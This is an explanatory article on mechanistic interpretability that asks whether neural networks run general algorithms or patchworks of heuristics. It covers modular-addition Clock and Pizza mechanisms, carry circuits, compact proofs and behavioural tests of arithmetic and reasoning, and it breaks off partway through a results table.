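# Telling whether an AI capability is a general algorithm or a patchwork of heuristics, and what that means for reliability

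## What counts as an algorithm and what counts as a patchwork of heuristics

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the procedure down, so people can train a network to add, translate or play chess without knowing how it does so. The network may run one general procedure on every input, or it may combine many narrow rules that each cover some of the inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside networks, often describe this as the difference between an algorithm and a "bag of heuristics". The difference matters for reliability because two networks can get the same score on a test but behave differently on inputs that the test left out.

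An algorithm here is a single procedure that the network applies in the same way to every input in a stated domain, and that is much shorter than a list of its answers. A heuristic is a rule that responds to a partial pattern in the input and favours some answers, but doesn't settle the answer alone. A heuristic ensemble is a set of many overlapping heuristics whose contributions add up to an answer. A lookup table stores pairs of inputs and answers, with no rule connecting them. A mechanism is any computation inside the network that produces a given behaviour, so the term covers all of these.

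### Looking inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that predicts how a text continues. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching interpretability to non-experts, gives the example of a Llama model that splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

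Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both add to the stream. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP layers work on one token position at a time and consist of many neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and, when active, adds its own fixed contribution, which pushes the prediction towards some tokens and away from others. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. *CircuitKIT* (2026) explains that researchers can treat the model as a wiring diagram of separate parts because all the components communicate through the stream. The paper presents a software toolkit for this work.

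A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), it shows whether some information is present at a given depth. For example, a probe might find a signal halfway through a model for whether a sum needs a carry. That would not establish that later layers use the signal. To find that out, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

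The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching off a part of the model, or fixing its activity at its average, and seeing what the model can no longer do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) contrasts this with only looking at which tokens an attention head attends to. Ablation gives evidence about what would happen without the head. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several ways to ablate a part: setting its activity to zero, to its mean, to a random value or to its value on another input. According to *CircuitKIT*, the choice of ablation method can even reverse the ranking of methods for finding the important parts.

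Activation patching, a more delicate method, overwrites some of a model's activity in one run with activity saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one piece of activity taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that piece was enough to account for the difference. In arithmetic, a researcher might take a model that correctly answers 37 + 41 and give one component the activity it had on 37 + 45. If the answer changes from 78 to 72, the component carries the last digit and not the tens.

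With enough such experiments, researchers can identify a circuit, the subset of a network's parts that carries out a given task. They then measure its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when only the circuit is working.

### Four ways to add

There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 addition problems with two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and at least four quite different machines can get them all right.

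One machine stores the 10,000 answers in a lookup table. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) offers the multiplication tables that children learn by heart as an everyday case. Another does column addition: for 37 + 45 it adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, adds 3, 4 and 1, and arrives at 82. A third has a dial with 200 marks, numbered 0 to 199. It turns the pointer 37 marks, then 45 more, and the pointer stands at 82, without any digits or carrying. (Small networks that learn clock arithmetic do something close to this.)

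The last machine adds two numbers from 0 to 99 by combining votes from two kinds of rules. Band rules respond only to which of twenty bands of five (0–4, 5–9 and so on) each number falls in. If one number is in 35–39 and the other is in 45–49, the band rule votes for every answer from 80 to 88. Last-digit rules respond only to the last digits. If these are 7 and 5, the rule votes for every answer ending in 2. For 37 + 45, only 82 gets both votes. This method always works because each band rule votes for nine consecutive numbers, and no two of them have the same last digit. So 400 band rules and 100 last-digit rules get all 10,000 sums right, though no single rule determines an answer. Language models that do arithmetic have neurons that work roughly like these rules. For example, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) classifies one neuron under both a rule about the digits of the result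 and a rule about its range.

No test on these 10,000 sums can tell the four machines apart. Three separate questions help describe how they differ: whether the machine uses the same computation across inputs, whether that computation is correct, and what its scope is, meaning the set of inputs on which the mechanism works as described. Calling something an algorithm shouldn't imply that it is correct, though people tend to conflate these questions. Column addition without carrying is an algorithm because it uses the same computation on every sum, but it gives 72 for 37 + 45. It gets a sum right only when the last digits add up to less than ten, which is 5,500 of the 10,000 cases.

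| Machine | Same computation on every sum? | Right on the 10,000 sums? | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No, a separate entry for each | All | The stored pairs |
| Column addition | Yes | All | Numbers of any length |
| Dial with 200 marks | Yes | All | Sums up to 199 |
| 500 voting rules | No, different rules for different inputs | All | Numbers below 100 |
| Column addition without carrying | Yes | 5,500 | Numbers of any length, with the same fault throughout |

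The heuristic ensemble is far more accurate than the faulty algorithm here, but the faulty algorithm's errors are predictable, since one sentence describes all 4,500 of them. If training had failed to produce one of the voting machine's band rules, 25 sums could be wrong, and testing the other 9,975 would not reveal the problem.

The machines also differ on off-distribution inputs, which are systematically unlike those used to train or test the model. Inputs of the familiar kind are in-distribution. Column addition and the dial both give 182 for 137 + 45. The table has no entry for this sum. In the voting machine, the last-digit rules still give votes to answers ending in 2, but no band rule applies, so twenty candidates tie. The dial also has a limit, and gives 40 for 150 + 90.

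### The objection that everything is a table

A finite network that takes inputs of limited length has only finitely many possible inputs. In principle, a table could list every input with the network's answer and match the network exactly. A definition of "algorithm" therefore has to explain why every such network isn't a lookup table.

In one sense, any machine with a finite number of possible inputs is a lookup table, and this applies to conversation as well as arithmetic. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that if two people exchange at most 10^20 bits, a finite table could hold a reply to every possible history of their conversation. But a description that fits every such machine can't distinguish one from another. The usual definition of an algorithm doesn't help either. In *Position*, a call for research on the algorithms in language models,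 Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) define an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs, which also describes a lookup table.

A lookup table and an algorithm differ in size. A table for two-digit sums has 10,000 entries, a table for three-digit sums has a million, and a table for twenty-digit sums has 10^40, while the instructions for column addition take a few lines at any length. The conversation table also grows exponentially and could not fit inside the observed universe.

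Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, turns this into a definition. Given a function f for which f(n)/n shrinks towards zero as n grows, a program P has an f-succinct algorithm if P implements some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)). The complete list of a network's weights specifies a computation but compresses nothing, so by this standard it doesn't count as the network's algorithm.

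Seiller also shows that the proportion of programs of size n with such a short description tends to zero as n grows. This result is about programs in general, so it doesn't establish that algorithms are rare in trained networks, whose weights are not picked at random. But it does rightly put the burden of proof on whoever says that a network runs an algorithm, and they should be able to write the short description down. The definition doesn't specify how short the description must be for a given network, because it concerns growth as size increases and a given network has only one size.

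### Rules that a short program could generate

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and thousands of neurons compute in parallel within each layer. Even a flawless algorithm implemented this way could look like a collection of small, unrelated rules.

A general algorithm can be built from parts that look like separate heuristics. For example, a parallel adder, a circuit for adding numbers, can work out the carries without going through the columns one by one from right to left. A carry arrives in a column exactly when some column further right adds up to ten or more and every column in between adds up to at least nine. Separate parts of the circuit can check all these conditions at once. Someone who examined the parts one at a time would see many local tests but no carrying procedure.

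Circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies such hardware in the abstract, handles this problem with a condition called uniformity. (Its "circuits" are networks of logic gates, not the subsets of a trained model defined earlier.) A logic circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so solving a problem at every size takes a family of circuits, one for each size. If any family were allowed, the circuit for size n could have the answer to "does program number n ever halt?" wired into it, and the family would solve a problem that no computer program can solve. Uniformity rules this out by requiring that one program, given n, print out the circuit for n. That program is a finite text, however many circuits it describes. On this view, the algorithm is the short generating program, and the circuits are the form it takes when everything runs in parallel.

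By that standard, the tidy voting machine from the previous section is a borderline case. Two sentences generate its 500 rules: "For each pair of last digits, favour the answers that end in the last digit of their sum. For each pair of bands starting at p and q, favour the answers from p + q to p + q + 8." The same sentences generate a larger set of rules for numbers below 1,000. The machine is a heuristic ensemble when described rule by rule, but an algorithm when described by the sentences that generate the rules. A trained network could easily be messier, with bands of uneven width, some overlapping and some missing. A generator for those rules would have to list the exceptions, and at some point it would be no shorter than the rules themselves. The network would then clearly be a heuristic ensemble, though it can still get every sum right if its rules happen to cover every case.

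The criterion applies to a single trained network only by analogy, because a single network is not a family. The analogy still makes it useful to ask whether something short would have produced a long list of discovered heuristics. It is unclear how strongly training favours lists that could be produced this way.

### Block's machine

Philosophers considered a version of this problem long before language models existed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a team of programmers who write out every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour and store them all in a very simple machine. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. After each new sentence from the person, it searches again for conversations that match the whole exchange so far. The machine could converse sensibly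 for an hour, but Block judged that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block estimated that there are 10^1500 possible conversations, based on 100 sentences with 10^15 sensible choices for each, but replied that a counterexample to a definition of intelligence only has to be logically possible. The definition could be amended to exclude machines whose resource needs grow explosively, but Block pointed out that it would then refer to what goes on inside the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine is disqualified by its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

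We can assess reliability without settling any of this. Block's machine is built to give a sensible answer to every input for an hour, so its inner workings never cause a failure in that time. A trained network, however, was trained on only some inputs, and its mechanism determines what happens on the rest. Block briefly mentions a variant that is closer to a trained network, which combines a fairly small store of conversations with a bag of tricks and would do only about as well as most people.

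### Are heuristics all there is?

Some interpretability researchers suspect that networks contain nothing but heuristics. In their view, every run of a network breaks down into small, simple functions learned from the training data, with many in each layer and the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. Enough of these functions chained together can look like reasoning. This view would explain why networks often contain several parts that do nearly the same job, since training could have produced similar rules side by side. It also makes research more manageable, because researchers can study heuristics one by one without first finding an overall design.

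Any system can be broken down into rules if the number of rules is unlimited. A chess program breaks down into logic gates that are each trivial to understand, but a list of the gates doesn't explain how it plays chess. Defenders of the view that networks are patchworks of heuristics admit that some versions of it are unfalsifiable. A testable version would need limits that a particular network could turn out to violate. For example, it could claim that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others in the layers below, or that a person can understand each heuristic by studying at most a few of its neighbours.

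Reducing algorithms to heuristics looks least useful for search and planning. Critics of the reduction accept that heuristics may contribute, for instance by suggesting which moves to consider. But if a network goes through the available moves, works out where each one leads, and chooses the best outcome, then it should still find the good move in a position unlike any in training, provided that it can work out the consequences. A list of the rules that fire along the way doesn't support this prediction until somebody notices that together they carry out a search, so the list could be accurate and still omit what matters for reliability. How often networks search in this way is an empirical question.

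### A matter of degree, and of level

A model can use both algorithms and heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review the interpretability findings and conclude that language models contain a hierarchy of mechanisms, from memorised fragments and shallow correlations up to compact circuits that capture a general principle, and that the cruder ones remain when better ones form. They recommend asking which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task. A model might have memorised the answer to 25 + 25, carry correctly on most other sums, and use rough rules for very long numbers. It is better to ask what share of a stated set of inputs such a model handles with one procedure than to ask whether it runs an algorithm.

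What counts as an algorithm also depends on the level of description. Eberle and colleagues borrow three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry it out. Even at the level of procedure, more than one description can be correct. Seiller's example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In one description, the program takes remainders repeatedly. In a more detailed one, it gets each remainder by repeated subtraction. A program that follows the detailed description also follows the other, so it runs both algorithms.

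A single mechanism can look like a patchwork when it is analyzed at the wrong level. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five small language models copy a token from earlier in the text, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. An automated search found 75 circuits, and those for rare tokens had different connections from those for common ones, as if the models had separate tricks for each. But connections from one circuit also worked for tokens of other frequencies, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

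To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one to copy from the prompt and the other to answer from a memorised table. The same tests did find two mechanisms. However, they compared connections between whole components, not features inside a component, so a patchwork could still be there at that finer level.

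## Starting from small networks whose algorithm is known

A claim that a large model runs an algorithm is easier to judge if we can compare the model with one whose algorithm researchers have worked out almost completely. The best examples are small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic. These tasks have exact answers, and some have so few possible inputs that researchers can run the network on all of them.

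### Numbers as angles

Modular addition is addition on a dial that goes back to zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. Modulo 10, for example, 7 + 8 is 5. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and kept the rest for testing. Then they worked out from the weights how the network gets its answers. Later authors named the network's method the Clock algorithm.

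The Clock turns numbers into angles. Modulo 10, each step on the dial is 36 degrees, so 7 is 252 degrees and 8 is 288 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the summed angle:

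cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 7 the cosine and sine are about −0.31 and −0.95, and for 8 they are about 0.31 and −0.95. The identities combine these into a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0, which is the point at 180 degrees.

The network then gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step. The right answer, 5, scores cos 0 = 1, the highest possible value. But 4 and 6 score 0.81, and modulo 113 the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. To widen the gap, the network adds up the scores from several dials with different step sizes. In the modulo 10 example, a second dial with steps of 108 degrees again gives 5 a score of 1, but gives 4 and 6 a score of −0.31. Over both dials together, 5 gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 0.5. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five dials,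 with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360/113 degrees. These multiples are called its key frequencies.

A formula can match a network's outputs by coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also checked it against the network's weights and neuron activity. The weights that turn neuron activity into scores could be reproduced almost exactly from ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The sine or cosine of w(a + b) explained over 90% of the variance in activity along these directions. Interventions gave stronger evidence. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output clearly raised the loss, the error that training is meant to minimise, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. If the network had also depended on other rules, removing them should have raised the loss.

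Nanda and colleagues' account was weakest at the MLP layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they did not explain how this layer produces the values the algorithm needs.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of a simpler network, which has 512 neurons and no attention and adds modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights follow a single cosine wave, and its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency with exactly twice the phase (the wave's starting point). One neuron alone gives a noisy, biased signal, but the phases are spread evenly around the circle, so the errors cancel when the neurons' outputs are added. One short formula generates all the neurons, so by the standard of the previous section the network runs an algorithm, even though the neurons look like separate heuristics whose outputs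 are combined.

### Grokking

The network trained on addition modulo 113 began by memorising. It soon answered all its training pairs correctly but did badly on unseen pairs for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

To test whether the network found the algorithm as suddenly as it seems to have, Nanda and colleagues went back over the training run with two measures based on the finished network's key frequencies. Restricted loss is the error when only those frequencies are kept in the output. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones should do little harm to them, but the Clock can't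 work without those five.

Until about epoch 1,400, the excluded loss fell together with the ordinary training loss, as expected if the network was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. The network was therefore forming the Clock, and increasingly using it on the training pairs, long before test performance improved. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers and test performance jumped. This was probably caused by weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, because the Clock requires smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Networks trained without weight decay or some similar pressure did not grok.

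So for thousands of epochs one network contained both a lookup table and a growing algorithm, and the algorithm did not show in its accuracy. But the two measures can only be calculated in hindsight, because they require the frequencies that the network ends up with. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### The Pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two networks that add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and the other had its attention fixed to weight the inputs equally. The Clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention makes easy, so it would be harder for the second network to implement. Zhong and colleagues concluded that this network used a different method, which they called the Pizza algorithm.

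The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two points. Modulo 10, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies at 270 degrees, slightly inside the circle. Doubling that angle gives 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of 5. The midpoint of 2 and 3 lies at 90 degrees, which doubles to the same position. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices.

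The trouble is that the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. 1 and 6 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself. So is the midpoint of 2 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 7 and the second to 9. In the formula this appears as an extra factor:

score for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is 0.95 for 7 and 8, and zero for 1 and 6. With an odd modulus such as 59, some pairs of numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, but none are exactly opposite. A network can also use several circles, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one is closer together on another.

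Both methods can get almost every sum right, so accuracy hardly separates them. A better behavioural sign is how strongly the network favours the right answer, which depends on the difference between the two inputs in the Pizza but shouldn't in the Clock. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to how much it varies overall. The ratio was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each input, and found the responses were 99% alike in the Pizza network and 33% alike in the Clock network. When they reduced the Pizza network to a single circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the formula predicts.

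This study shows that a formula can fit a network fairly well and still describe the wrong algorithm. With one circle isolated, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, while the Pizza formula explained 99%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza algorithm, researchers might have accepted the Clock formula as a reasonable description and treated the remaining variance as noise.

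Two later papers by overlapping teams argue that the split is less deep than it looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 7 + 8 is odd and divisible by 5, and 5 is the only number from 0 to 9 that is both, so 7 + 8 modulo 10 is 5. A prime modulus has no factors to use in this way, but according to McCracken and colleagues, networks do something similar but approximate. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of neighbours on its own circle, and only one answer belongs to all the groups. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this pattern in transformers and in simpler networks, with one to four layers.

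In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the pure Clock doesn't arise in ordinary training. They studied 703 networks and also examined the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Its first layer contained the same disc of midpoints as the Pizza network.

This is good evidence that the two networks share a first step. It doesn't fully explain why their scores behave so differently (0.17 against 0.85), so some difference in the later steps, or in degree, probably remains. The shared template also predicts less than the Pizza formula does, because it doesn't specify which pairs will have the thinnest margins. Everyone in this dispute agrees that the networks put numbers on circles and combine several frequencies. For a user who only wants to know whether the network can add any pair, that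 may be enough. (Whether language models also add with a Clock is harder to establish, since other descriptions fit them too.)

### Carrying digits

Ordinary addition has a difficulty that modular addition lacks. A transformer writes its answer from left to right, so it has to produce the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on the last column. For example, 555 + 444 is 999, but 555 + 445 is 1000.

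Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit addition questions. They found that the model works on each answer digit separately. For a middle digit, one attention head adds the two digits in that column and ignores carries. Another checks the next column to the right for a carry or a sum of exactly nine, which would pass a carry along. A third checks two columns to the right for a carry. On questions that need no carry, ablating the digit-adding head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP layer then looks up the answer in a memorised table of 60 combinations, but they did not test this.

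If that description is right, no part of the model uses digits from three columns to the right. It should therefore manage 45 + 55 but fail on 445 + 555, where the carry has to pass through two columns that each add up to nine. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and confirmed it by experiment. The fault is easy to miss on an ordinary test, because only one column in ten adds up to nine. A later copy of the one-layer model got 12,621 of a million questions wrong, an accuracy of nearly 99%.

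Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, report that training the one-layer model on more of the hard cases made training faster but did not lower the loss, and that the loss fell substantially only when they added a second layer. They then trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits and extra examples of rare cases.

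The accurate models label each column as "carry", "no carry" or, if the digits add up to nine, "undecided". An undecided column takes its label from the column to its right. In 555 + 445, the labels from left to right are undecided, undecided and carry. Both undecided columns therefore become "carry", so the leading digit is 1. This procedure works for any number of consecutive undecided columns.

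Of the 46 models, 29 got fewer than ten questions in a million wrong. The ten-digit addition model got none wrong. The longest carry chains make up about 3 in 10,000 ten-digit questions, so a million random questions would contain around 300 of them, enough to reveal the old fault if it remained. The 14-digit model made 199 errors.

Quirke and colleagues then searched the models for the parts this procedure needs. They found all of them in each of the 27 accurate models that could add, though different models used different heads for the same job. In one five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 components and fixed the rest at their average activity, and the model kept 94% of its accuracy. When they kept a random 48 instead, it lost all of its accuracy. With the original 48 and a harsher ablation, which gave the other components activity from different inputs, the model kept 62%, so the 94%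 depends partly on the choice of ablation.

The same test showed that their account of subtraction was incomplete. In a six-digit model that both adds and subtracts, the parts they had identified kept only about half of the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer. The missing parts were heads that can substitute for one another, so ablating any one of them has almost no effect. Restoring about ten components brought the figure to at least 94%.

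The case for these models is strong, but Quirke and colleagues did the detailed causal tests on only four of them. Each model also handles numbers of only one length, so the results don't show that a ten-digit model could add eleven-digit numbers. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, independently found a similar division of labour in other small transformers, where the first layer mostly adds digits and the second handles carries.

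### Turning a mechanism into a proof

Testing a million questions out of 10 billion leaves 99.99% of them untested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use knowledge of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copy the number that gets the most.

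The proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The simplest such program runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of compute. A program that always returns zero is also valid, but it gives no information about the network's accuracy.

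Knowing the mechanism allows shortcuts between these extremes. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network of this type is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixed sequences built from them. The program then only has to check the simple ones. It can save more work by treating all sufficiently small numbers as a single case, since they receive little of the network's attention. But the proof must allow for the worst case in whatever the program doesn't check, which weakens the guarantee.

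| What the program checks | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Simple sequences only | 95.31% | 2^25 |
| Simple sequences, with small numbers treated as one worst case | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of how the parts add up | 34.9% | 2^21 |

Checking only the simple sequences cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Better understanding can also tighten the bound for the same amount of computation. Some of the proofs that need less computation assume that attention depends only on the size of a number, and these gave higher guarantees for the networks where this was closer to true.

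A lookup table would offer no such shortcuts, because someone would have to check every entry. A short proof with a high guarantee is therefore evidence that the network has a regular structure that somebody has understood. A low guarantee is much harder to interpret. The first and third rows of the table describe the same networks, so their accuracy is the same.

Low guarantees often come from small errors that add up. Any simplified description of a network leaves something out at each step. The resulting errors mostly stay small in the real network, but the proof has to allow for them combining in the most harmful way. In one case, this worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

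Proofs can also help to choose between rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to assess explanations that researchers found by other methods. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs this way on networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and neither explanation yielded a useful guarantee of accuracy. Wu and colleagues' own explanation, which draws on both, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks they trained, and the proof ran only three times faster than checking every input.

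As of 2026, compact proofs have not scaled far beyond small networks like these. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main bottleneck is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand. It suggests starting from a crosscoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into simpler features. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies to pretrained transformers, but each of its certificates covers only inputs within a limited distance of one example.

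## Designing behavioural tests on which the two kinds disagree

Nobody can yet write a useful proof of this kind for a large language model, so people who want to know how one gets its answers usually start by testing its behaviour. They need inputs on which an algorithm and a heuristic ensemble should give different answers. An ordinary test set doesn't help much, because it comes from the same source as the training data.

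### Why equal scores don't settle the matter

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen demonstrated the problem in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models used the heuristic of answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This is usually right, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored about 84% on the ordinary test but got most of the pairs wrong when the heuristic and the correct answer differed.

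McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT for this task 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

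D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data. They found examples in image recognition, medicine and language. An ordinary test score therefore doesn't show which mechanism the training produced. A behavioural finding also applies only to the trained model that was tested, so anyone who retrains the model has to repeat the test.

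### Fixing what is under test

A language model can reach an answer in at least three ways. It can answer directly, using a single pass through its layers to produce the next token. It can reason step by step, writing intermediate results and using them as input before it answers. It can also use another program, such as a calculator, for part of the work.

A model can use different mechanisms in its written steps and in a single pass. It might write out column addition perfectly while getting each single-digit sum, such as 7 + 5, from a lookup table. An algorithm in the written steps is therefore little evidence of one in the single pass, and vice versa. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7. It got 82.3% right when it answered directly but 60.2% when told to think step by step, although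 the written steps helped in base 9.

Giving a model a tool moves the possible failures from the calculation to the instructions the model writes for the tool. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained one version of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, to add five-digit numbers directly and another to write a single command for a calculator. Both were perfect on five-digit sums and had little or no success on longer ones. The length of the numbers makes no difference to a calculator, so the second version must have failed at writing the command. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a method in which the model writes a program was the least robust when names and numbers in school mathematics problems changed. If the model writes the wrong program for a problem, the answer will be wrong even though the computer runs the program correctly.

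Testers also need to check that the model answers in a single pass. An instruction to write only the answer doesn't guarantee this, because many models generate reasoning before they reply, and their providers may not show it.

### Writing down the predictions

The next step, before running any tests, is to write down what each candidate mechanism would do and pick inputs on which the predictions differ. For example, distinguishing column addition from the dial with 200 marks requires sums above 199.

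To test the claim that a model uses heuristics, the tester has to name the heuristics and say which wrong answers they would give, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did. Otherwise the claim isn't a prediction, because some collection of heuristics could produce almost any result. The claim that a model uses an algorithm needs detail too, since the algorithm may have a limited scope and the network may make occasional mistakes in carrying it out.

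| Test | One algorithm that covers the test inputs | Heuristic ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Longer inputs | Accuracy stays level, or falls by a constant factor per extra step | Accuracy drops where the familiar range ends |
| Symbolic variants | About the same accuracy on every version | Accuracy depends on the particular names and values |
| Changed rules | Little change, if the rule is a setting of the algorithm | Answers drift back to the usual rule |
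| Error patterns | A short description covers most errors | Errors depend on which heuristics are weak or missing |
| Fine-tuning on a new task | One rule extends to all the new cases | Different samples imply different rules |

These are typical patterns, and a particular candidate may predict something else.

### Longer inputs

Long inputs are the most direct test of scope. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 random sums of two numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code.

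The models could have an algorithm and still show a decline like this, because small error rates compound with length. Suppose that a model does column addition and gets each column right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets a whole sum of n columns right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.999, that is 98% for 20 columns and 90% for 100. The tester should therefore plot the logarithm of accuracy against length. A constant error rate per column gives a straight line, while a mechanism that fails beyond a certain length gives a sudden drop.

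The Mamba models are a clear case of a sudden drop. A model with perfect accuracy on five-digit sums must have a low slip rate per column, and at that rate it would also get most six-digit and seven-digit sums right if its method worked at those lengths. What these models learned was therefore tied to the length they had practised. It could still be either an algorithm or a patchwork of heuristics, because an algorithm can be built for one length, as in the small transformers that label each column for carries.

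### Symbolic variants

A symbolic variant is a test problem regenerated from a template with new values, so that the solution method stays the same. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made harder sets, one with two extra conditions per problem and one with a remark that has no bearing on the answer. These are some of their results, in per cent:

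| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
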